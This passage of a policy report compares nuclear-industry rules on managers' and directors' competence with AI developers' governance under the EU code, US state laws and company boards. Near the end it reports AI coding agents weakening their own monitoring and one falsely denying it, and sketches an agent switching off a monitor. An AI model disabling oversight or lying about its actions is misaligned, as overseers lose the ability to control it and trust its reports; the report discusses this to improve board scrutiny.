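Research on workplace injuries does not supply the missing evidence. *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety* (Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues, 2021) reports a "total lack of research" on the basic mechanics of how boards affect workers' health and safety. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026) reviews leaders' roles and competencies to inform an international standard, but it too is about workers' health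 and safety, and such findings may not apply to reactor accidents. In the American survey, a site's overall safety culture score was not significantly correlated with its injury rate in either year, but it was significantly correlated with several measures of how the plant ran.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, still held back the coolant.

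The plant met the usual formal standards. Its operators held NRC licences, INPO had accredited its training programmes, and the federal training rule covered its technicians and engineers. The NRC's oversight programme rated it a good performer. INPO's rating is confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether it was more critical.

There had been plenty of warning. During refuelling in 2000, workers saw rust-coloured acid deposits on the vessel head. Fine rust clogged filters in the containment building so often that staff changed them every few days. Managers had repeatedly put off a modification, first proposed in 1990, that would have made the head easier to inspect and clean. In late 2001 the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it keep running until 16 February.

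FirstEnergy, the owner, concluded from its own investigation that managers had focused on production and done the minimum that regulations required. It also found that its bonus scheme rewarded senior people more for production than for safety. An NRC task force criticized the company for not giving safety problems enough attention. It also criticized the NRC and the industry for not following up similar leaks at other plants. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million. In 2006 the company accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC.

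Ignorance played some part, because staff believed that boric acid would stay dry on the hot vessel head and do little damage. A manager who knew more about corrosion might have questioned this, but even one with no training in metallurgy could have asked why the filters were full of rust. As at Peach Bottom, the requirements for training and experience did not prevent poor management.

This one case cannot prove that qualifications are useless. Managers at other plants found and repaired leaks early, and some may have done so because of what they knew. Investigators give those cases much less attention.

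### What a better study would need

Reactor accidents are too rare for researchers to measure how a qualification rule affects them, and even unplanned shutdowns are now uncommon. The 2007 figure works out at about 0.5 per reactor a year. If better-qualified managers cut that by a fifth, to 0.4, a researcher would need about 700 reactor-years of operation with such managers and 700 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With US reactors split evenly between the two groups, the study would take about 15 years. A study of boards would be harder still, because INPO has only 22 member companies.

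Researchers therefore need outcomes that occur more often and are closer to managers' decisions, such as the time between a warning and a repair, or the number of times a company postpones the same safety modification. At Davis-Besse, both measures would have been poor while the official indicators were good. Researchers also need to test managers' knowledge directly, for example by asking them to explain an assumption in the safety case, because a degree or ten years' service may be a poor guide to what they know. They need to do this before the outcomes are known, at companies with both good and bad records.

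Good companies probably hire good managers and also buy good equipment, so comparing companies at one point in time can't show clearly whether the managers make plants safer. Following the same plants as their managers change would be better. American plants also work under different editions of the qualification standard, which allows some comparison, although older plants tend to have older editions.

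INPO could run a small experiment on executives and directors with its four-week reactor course. It could decide by lot which of two groups attends first, then, before the second group attends, give both the same board papers containing a deliberate mistake, such as a pump flow that the plant's pipes cannot deliver. If those who had taken the course found the mistake no more often than those still waiting, there would be little reason to make the course compulsory. If they found it more often, researchers would still have to show that directors ask about such mistakes in real meetings and that managers act on their questions.

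## What AI developers must show today about the competence of managers and directors

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have rules for companies that train the most advanced AI models. As of December 2026, none of them requires a manager or director to have any particular knowledge or experience. The rules mostly concern published safety plans, incident reporting and, in Europe, the division of responsibility within a company.

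| Text | Responsible person | Required knowledge or experience | Effect on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Executives who own the risk, and a separate one who monitors it | Only for people who evaluate models | A committee of the board or an independent body oversees risk |
| California, SB 53 | None named | None | Directors receive staff warnings every quarter |
| New York, RAISE Act | Three contacts for officials' questions | None | None |
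| Illinois, SB 315 | Three contacts; auditors also assess which senior staff are responsible | Only for auditors | Directors receive staff warnings every quarter |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model. The safety and security chapter of the code of practice gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign it have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The experts who led the drafting assumed these obligations would apply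 to only 5 to 15 providers.

The code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asks signatories to define who is responsible for risk at every level of the organisation. It presumes that a company has done so if it allocates four jobs in this way:

- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk committee, or to an independent council.
- **Ownership** of the risks goes to "suitable" executives who also run the work that creates them, such as the head of research.
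- **Monitoring** goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not be responsible for research or product development.
- **Assurance** goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board or council whether the company's processes are adequate.

Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements. Separating the executive who runs research from the one who monitors its risks resembles the British practice of keeping a plant's design authority independent of its operations department.

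The code says much less about what these people should know. Its glossary defines "appropriate" but not "suitable". Suppose a developer appoints a chief risk officer who has spent her career in insurance and has never worked with an AI model. She meets the condition that she have no research or product duties, and the code doesn't require any test of whether she could recognise a badly designed evaluation.

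As in the nuclear industry, the requirements are vaguer towards the top of the company, and the code is more specific about the people who carry out the evaluations. Their teams must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. The code lists three indications of this: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; development of a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a directly relevant field. If the field is too new for that, equivalent study or work in a related field can count. Outside evaluators need significant expertise in the risk and experience of testing models.

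Management bodies must also check whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge". A company could satisfy this requirement by giving an inexperienced executive good advisers. This is reasonable, but it works only if the executive knows when to consult them.

The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these companies, receives each signatory's full safety framework, including its allocation of responsibilities. It also receives a report on each model that describes how the company decided to proceed. Officials can therefore tell which post or committee made a decision. A company seeking to license a new American reactor must go further and submit its managers' résumés.

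Officials must also be competent to decide whether an executive is "suitable". When the code came out, the experts who had led its drafting supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and wanted faster recruitment and higher pay for technical specialists.

### The three state laws

The state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

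The framework has to describe the company's "internal governance practices" for carrying it out. That phrase appears in all three laws, but none specifies what the practices should be. SB 53, as it appears in AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require a safety committee, a responsible executive or any training for directors.

A company can nevertheless turn its own promises into legal duties, because all three states can penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its framework. If a framework requires the chief risk officer to approve every release, the developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million in California for releasing a model without her approval. Japan's nuclear regulator similarly had TEPCO write its president's promises into its operating rules. But the regulator had demanded those promises, whereas an AI developer chooses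 its own and can later weaken them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

California's law affects boards mainly through its whistleblower protections. Large developers must let employees who work on serious safety risks report dangers anonymously within the company. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

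Illinois has the same requirement, in almost the same words as California's SB 53. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, nevertheless presents it as an advance on California. The firm correctly notes that New York has no whistleblower provisions.

These reports could give directors a warning that managers would rather keep to themselves. But the California and Illinois laws do not require directors to understand or act on the warnings they receive. When TEPCO's chairman and president heard about the tsunami risk, they neither understood the warning nor acted on it.

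New York and Illinois also require a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Although this is a little like a licence, the contents listed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are the company's names and addresses, its main owners, and a first, second and third contact. A lawyer with no technical knowledge could serve as the first contact, who is responsible for receiving officials' questions about the law.

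A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Neither state's list includes the developer's directors, although an applicant for an American reactor licence must name its own.

### Illinois's audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of large frontier developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the annual audits start on 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company that later becomes a large developer has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

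The audit checks whether the developer complies with the rules on frameworks, including whether it follows its own framework. The engrossed Senate text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The signed act's wording may differ slightly.

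This is the closest any of the state laws comes to examining managers. An auditor could report that nobody senior is in charge of the framework, or that the person in charge has no authority to delay a release. The law does not require the auditor to assess whether that person is competent.

It does set a standard for the auditor, which Morrison Foerster summarises as demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models. The Senate text is looser. It requires the auditor to be competent to perform the audit, which includes experience of employing or contracting with people who have that expertise. An accounting firm that had hired such specialists could therefore have the relevant experience even if the lead auditor, who signs the report, had none.

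The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, so people outside the company will learn more about its internal controls than a nuclear plant's neighbours can learn about the plant's INPO rating.

### OpenAI's safety and security committee

OpenAI's board created a committee in May 2024 to make recommendations on safety and security. Its members at the time, according to OpenAI (2024), were board chair Bret Taylor, two other directors, and chief executive Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee his own management.

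That September the company removed this conflict and gave the committee new powers to supervise the safety evaluations of new models and to delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. According to Fortune (2024), the new chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

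Kolter's expertise is directly relevant, as OpenAI (2024) described his research as mainly about AI safety, alignment and the robustness of machine learning systems. Nakasone knows about security from his time commanding US Cyber Command. The other two brought experience of business and law. This is roughly the mixture that ONR looks for on a licensee's board.

In 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit foundation. In a memorandum signed with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, it committed to putting safety and security ahead of financial considerations. Fortune (2025) reported that the memorandum names only two people, Bonta and Kolter. Kolter sits on the foundation's board and may attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. He said the agreements largely confirmed that the committee would keep its existing powers.

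Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the committee in September 2026. He also joined the foundation's board and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Kolter still chairs the committee, which now has five members if the other three from 2024 have stayed.

Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that rapid progress could lead to a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. A director who says this publicly on joining is unlikely to assume, as TEPCO's executives did, that everything is already safe. He and Kolter have the technical background to question what researchers tell them, but no law requires OpenAI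 to choose successors who have it.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the trust gained the right to choose a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic said the trustees' expertise covered AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano was one of the first five, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in 2025. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so the mix of expertise can change quickly.

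The trust's main power is to appoint directors, and it would have to work through those directors to stop a release. Its early choices were Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both had run technology companies, but neither came from AI safety research.

The responsible scaling officer, a post under Anthropic's own safety policy, had more direct control over releases. In the October 2024 version of the policy, which Anthropic has since revised, this officer and the chief executive decided together whether the safeguards on a more capable model were good enough. Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder of the company, took the post that month. He was also the company's chief science officer, so he knew the technology very well but was less independent of research than the EU code requires its monitoring executive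 to be.

Google DeepMind has relied on internal councils. Its February 2025 safety framework listed three bodies that might review and approve the company's response when a model approached a dangerous level of capability: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council jointly with the head of responsibility. These leaders had technical knowledge and authority, but they worked for the company whose models they reviewed.

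### Counterparts to the nuclear requirements

The table compares the main nuclear requirements for each role with the nearest legal or code requirement for AI developers. It leaves out what developers do by choice.

| Nuclear role | Nuclear requirement | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator and senior reactor operator | NRC examination and personal licence | None |
| Technicians and engineers | Training based on an analysis of the job | Indicative qualifications for model evaluators in the EU code, but no required training programme |
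| Plant manager and heads of department | Minimum experience in the US; demonstrated competence in the UK | "Suitable" executives in the EU code, with no minimum or assessment |
| Chief nuclear officer | In NRC guidance, a corporate officer with no distracting duties | An executive in the EU code who monitors risk and does not run research or products |
| Chief executive | No formal qualification; voluntary INPO courses | None |
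| Board | In ONR guidance, a suitable mix of directors, an induction and a collective understanding of safety | An oversight committee in the EU code, and quarterly staff warnings in California and Illinois |

Requirements in the nuclear and AI industries differ most for the people who operate the systems. An engineer at an AI developer can start a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, or change the safeguards on a model with millions of users, without passing any outside examination. The difference is smaller for executives and directors, largely because the nuclear requirements for them are weaker than those for operators.

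Nuclear regulators also judge an organisation before it starts work, and can sometimes remove individuals afterwards. None of the three state laws requires a developer to prove its competence before it trains a model. Neither those laws nor the EU code lets officials veto a named manager.

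## Which nuclear requirements could transfer to AI developers

Nuclear qualification rules work under circumstances that mostly don't apply to AI developers. A reactor operator's job changes slowly, many people have done it before, engineers understand the main hazards well, and the company needs a licence to which a regulator can attach conditions. Licensing individuals depends on nearly all of these circumstances, while assessing a board depends on much less. Whether a requirement could transfer therefore depends more on the requirement itself than on whether AI resembles nuclear power in general.

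### The nuclear analogy and its critics

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the nuclear comparison cautiously and prefers aviation as a model for now. He proposes that a government agency or authorised private organisations test the most powerful AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may later look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that stricter measures may then be necessary.

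None of the measures in Amodei's essay concerns managers' competence. Aviation regulators examine both pilots and aircraft, but Amodei uses only aircraft inspection as a model.

The day after OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company had to be able to make "very confident safety cases and claims", and gave the public's anxiety as the reason (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A nuclear safety case faces a tougher test, because a regulator can refuse it. Haddon-Cave's complaint about the Nimrod applies here too, because people who write a document to reassure others may not look very hard for dangers.

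The science is also less settled for AI than for reactors. Nobody can reliably calculate what an AI model will do with an unfamiliar instruction, the way an engineer can calculate how quickly a stuck valve will drain a reactor. For now, an AI safety case would have to depend mostly on tests and on the barriers around the model.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the analogy because AI is a general-purpose technology with fairly low barriers to entry. People can download, copy and modify many advanced models. This is a good argument against trying to control AI like uranium, but a weaker one against rules for managers, because those rules concern how a company runs a dangerous operation and few companies can afford to train a frontier model. However, if a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, even very competent managers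 cannot recall it.

Other critics think nuclear comparisons serve the companies that make them. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt his competitors. The technology investor David Sacks says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the US state driving licence offices, which are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

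That is true, but an industry can thrive while its smaller companies disappear, and a training department takes a larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. Regulators can reduce this burden by matching the requirements to the risk, as the NRC's new rules do for reactors that depend less on their operators. American state laws on AI similarly reserve their strictest duties for large developers. This protects start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model from those duties.

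### What each mechanism needs

| Mechanism | What it needs | Does AI development supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual licences | A stable job and an agreed body of knowledge | No |
| Minimum experience | Many experienced people, whose experience stays useful | Barely |
| Job-based training | Tasks that last long enough to analyse, and reports of what goes wrong | Partly |
| UK competence test | A licence to attach conditions to, and inspectors who can judge the answers | Not yet |
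| Intelligent customer capability | Staff who can judge work that others have done | Mostly |
| Peer accreditation | Shared reputational risk, willingness to share information, and a regulator's backing | Partly |
| Board assessment | A competent assessor with access to directors and their papers | It could |

### Licences, experience and training

An NRC operator's licence can last six years because the reactor will change little in that time. Amodei points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. An examination written for AI engineers four years ago would probably be useless today. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) attributes the safe operation of existing reactors to systems of training, accreditation and oversight that took decades of trial and error to develop. AI developers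 may have less time to develop comparable systems.

It is also hard to say who the operator is. A licensed person works the controls at a nuclear plant, but software agents do some of the equivalent work at an AI developer, and a licence for human engineers would not cover them.

A developer could more easily copy the British role of duly authorised person. It would let only named people start its largest training runs or change a model's safeguards, and it would first test whether they understood the consequences. It would also have to restrict its AI agents' access, because an agent with an authorised engineer's permissions can make the same changes without passing any test.

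Minimum experience requirements are a poor fit for a young industry. Nobody has managed anything like today's AI models for the 10 to 15 years that the IAEA recommends for a plant manager. The EU code's figure of three years' experience for people who evaluate models is more realistic. For senior managers, the IAEA's distinction between general experience and familiarity with one plant is useful. A developer could reasonably hire a head of safety who has run something hazardous, such as an airline's maintenance department, and teach that person about AI.

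A drawback of requiring years of experience at a frontier developer is that a new company would have to hire its managers from its rivals, because only a handful of companies could provide that experience.

The systems approach to training should transfer better, because it is a method for deciding what to teach and includes a step for revising what is taught. Suppose a job analysis at an AI developer finds that staff must check whether proposed software changes weaken the company's monitoring of its agents. Instructors could give trainees 20 changes, three of which remove a check in a way that is easy to miss, and pass the trainees who find all three. When an agent evades the monitoring in a new way, the instructors would add that case to the exercise.

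This analysis requires honest records of what has gone wrong, but not a complete theory of how AI models behave. Its weakness is that an analyst can list only tasks that somebody has thought of. A developer whose jobs change every few months would do best to start with tasks that are likely to last, such as stopping a system, investigating an alert and approving a change to a safeguard.

### Judging competence and bought-in work

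Britain's Condition 12 specifies no job titles or years of service, so it could apply to a new technology. But it is a condition of a licence, and AI developers don't need a licence. A developer could make a similar promise in its published safety framework, though state officials could enforce it only until the developer removed it.

A regulator for AI developers may find it harder to recruit qualified inspectors than to obtain legal powers. Amodei raises the old objection that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. An ONR inspector can ask an engineer to explain a shutdown circuit and recognise a bad answer. The equivalent for AI is someone who understands frontier models and does not work for a company that trains them. There seem to be few such people, and some of them, like Paul Christiano, have moved between government and the companies. A new regulator would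 probably have to recruit from the companies it inspects, as nuclear regulators have often done, and match their pay.

Intelligent customer capability looks more promising. Developers already use outside evaluators, and auditors may soon provide more of their safety evidence. Developers' own staff should be able to specify that work and notice if it is bad, which the Nimrod project team could not do.

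The same discipline would be useful inside the company. If AI models write most of a developer's code, its engineers are in much the same position as a licensee that has hired a contractor. Someone has to define the work, supervise it and decide whether to accept it. ONR defines a contractor as an organisation or a person, so its guide does not cover software agents, but an inspector could ask the same questions about their work. The guide lists directors, executives and those responsible for computer systems, purchasing and training among the people who typically have intelligent customer roles.

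A nuclear design authority should be able to reproduce the calculations behind its plant, but no developer can do the same for everything a large model does. Agents can also write code faster than people can read it. A developer that took the duty seriously would have to limit how much work it gave its agents, which is expensive, or rely on other AI systems to check some of it, which comes close to outsourcing its thinking.

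### An INPO for AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, rather than on INPO.

FINRA could be a precedent for qualification rules. It requires brokers and many of their supervisors to pass examinations, and it can bar people from the industry. INPO does neither. But federal law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight for their planned standards authority too, Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They now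 intend to go ahead without it and hope to launch the authority by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A company could presumably leave if it disliked the authority's assessment of its managers.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines industry groups in aviation and nuclear power and concludes that voluntary initiatives can help govern AI by drawing on the companies' own expertise and resources. This is an advantage because few AI experts work outside those companies.

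Bhardwaj writes in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that the largest AI companies are "hostages of one another", which recalls Rees's description of the utilities. But Bhardwaj describes two pressures. One is the fear of losing credibility because of another company's accident, which gives each company a reason to make its rivals more careful. The other is a race, in which one company's recklessness pushes the rest to follow. The utilities that founded INPO felt the first pressure strongly but hardly felt the second, because they were regional monopolies.

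AI developers also seem less afraid than nuclear operators that one company's failure will lead to punishment for the whole industry. Just Security (2025) reports that after Fukushima, Japan's government halted all plans for new reactors and Germany shut down all 17 of its reactors. OpenAI's disclosures of hacking by its models had no comparable effect. On 29 September 2026, President Trump promised that the government would not limit AI's development.

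American nuclear companies also share the cost of accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner must contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that this made the utilities one another's insurers and led them to set up INPO. He gives the NRC almost no credit, which is hard to reconcile with its role at Peach Bottom, but his point about insurance is still a good one. A government could create a similar pool for AI developers, which would give each a financial reason to care whether the others' managers were competent.

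The September accord between Trump and the leaders of six technology companies is looser. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to test them, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Rugaber and colleagues quote Trump calling the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They're going to be policing each other." The steps AP describes include no test of the committee members' knowledge.

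Not everyone in the industry wants peer review. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg signed the accord, but two weeks earlier he had reportedly advised Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A body without some of the largest developers would have much less influence over the industry's weakest managers than INPO has.

Several outside critics think self-regulation needs government backing. Steele (2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that industry bodies can have only a narrow role, in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) calls for binding enforcement or federal oversight. INPO's history supports this view. In 2010, the co-chairman of the White House commission on the Deepwater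 Horizon oil spill suggested that the oil industry might copy INPO, but said any new body should be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal.

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. His concern is particularly relevant to tests of managers, because a government that could declare an executive unfit could use that power against a company it disliked.

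Accreditation of staff training would be the easiest part of INPO's work to copy. A reviewer from a rival company could read a developer's job analyses and watch its classes without learning how it trains its models. A full review of how the company is run would expose much more. Utilities also lend hundreds of experts a year for these reviews, and the AI industry would struggle to do the same because it has few to spare.

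### Competition law

A standards body also brings rivals together, which can be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

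The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to rivals agreeing on a slower pace among themselves, because subscribers would get less for their money. Their lead lawyer also argues that leaving safety to private agreements between profit-seeking companies is dangerous.

A company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international system to control the pace. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. Senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world"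 in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

The lawsuit is about the pace of development. An agreement to teach directors how AI models fail would be much easier to defend, because subscribers lose nothing if a rival's board is better informed. The legal risk grows when a standard keeps competitors out or slows releases. If three large developers required every safety manager to have worked at a frontier developer for five years, a start-up could argue that they had agreed to exclude it. A peer review that examined a company's next model would also reveal its plans to competitors.

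INPO bans commercial use of its information. An AI body could go further by having its own staff carry out the reviews, without letting members see one another's results. That would lose some of the peer pressure INPO relies on. A law that set the qualifications would avoid much of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than each other.

### Assessing a board's decision to release a model

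Most of ONR's questions about boards would make sense at any company with a serious hazard, and an assessor could use them without a settled job description for directors. But directors must be required to let the assessor in. The auditors that Illinois will require could do some of this work, though they would have to do it more often than ONR does, because an AI developer might release several generations of models in five years.

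Suppose a developer wants to release an agent that writes and runs software for its customers. The managers argue in a paper to the board that the agent is acceptably safe because a separate system monitors its actions and alerts staff, who can stop it. This argument depends on the agent not interfering with the monitor.

OpenAI's experience suggests that this assumption can fail. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company reported in October 2026 that agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's internal monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

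Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not count them among its most severe. A board that hears only about the most severe incidents might never learn of similar ones. Severity is a poor guide to what a board needs to know. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 caused no disaster, but it was a warning of the accident at Three Mile Island. Directors should hear about any incident that contradicts an assumption in the safety case, even if it did no harm.

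An assessor using ONR's questions would first ask how the mix of directors ensures that the board understands safety. Suppose this board has nine members, and only the chief executive and the head of research have worked with AI models. Both want to release the agent. The other seven include able people from banking, retail and law, but the board has no AI expertise that is independent of the proposal.

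The board also needs a way to know that its safety information is reliable. The managers' paper reports that alerts fell from 40 to 30 in October and presents this as an improvement. The table adds two figures that the paper left out.

| | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent worked | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Sessions the monitor covered | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| Alerts | 40 | 30 |

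In both months the monitor raised one alert for every 5,000 sessions it covered, so the agent's behaviour had not improved. The monitor had missed 50,000 sessions, which would have produced another 10 alerts at the same rate. The true number could be much higher if the agent had switched the monitor off in some of those sessions, because those are probably not typical.

The former banker could find this by simple division if she knew to ask how many sessions the monitor had covered. To ask that, she has to understand that a lack of alerts is reassuring only if the monitor was working. She also has to know that the agent's account of what it did is weak evidence, so the session count should come from records the agent can't change, such as the company's billing records. The operators at Three Mile Island wrongly trusted their instruments, and directors can make the same mistake with a monitoring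 report.

Suppose the managers then reply that they have moved the monitor out of the agent's reach. Judging this answer takes technical knowledge, because someone has to ask whether the agent could get access another way, who tried to make it do so, and whether the tests included ordinary instructions as well as obvious attacks. OpenAI said it was making monitoring harder to disable and developing evaluations of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. If this developer has no such evaluations yet, a director with the right background would know that the fix is largely untested. The seven outsiders would need either such a director on the board or an adviser who does not report to the head of research.

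Stenhoff advises inspectors that a safety decision made under uncertainty should be "appropriately and demonstrably conservative". The board could postpone the release until the evaluations are ready, or release the agent to a few customers and require the company to suspend it whenever the monitor covers less than 99% of sessions. At 200,000 sessions a month, that limit would still allow up to 2,000 to go unmonitored, and the directors should ask what the agent could do in one of them.
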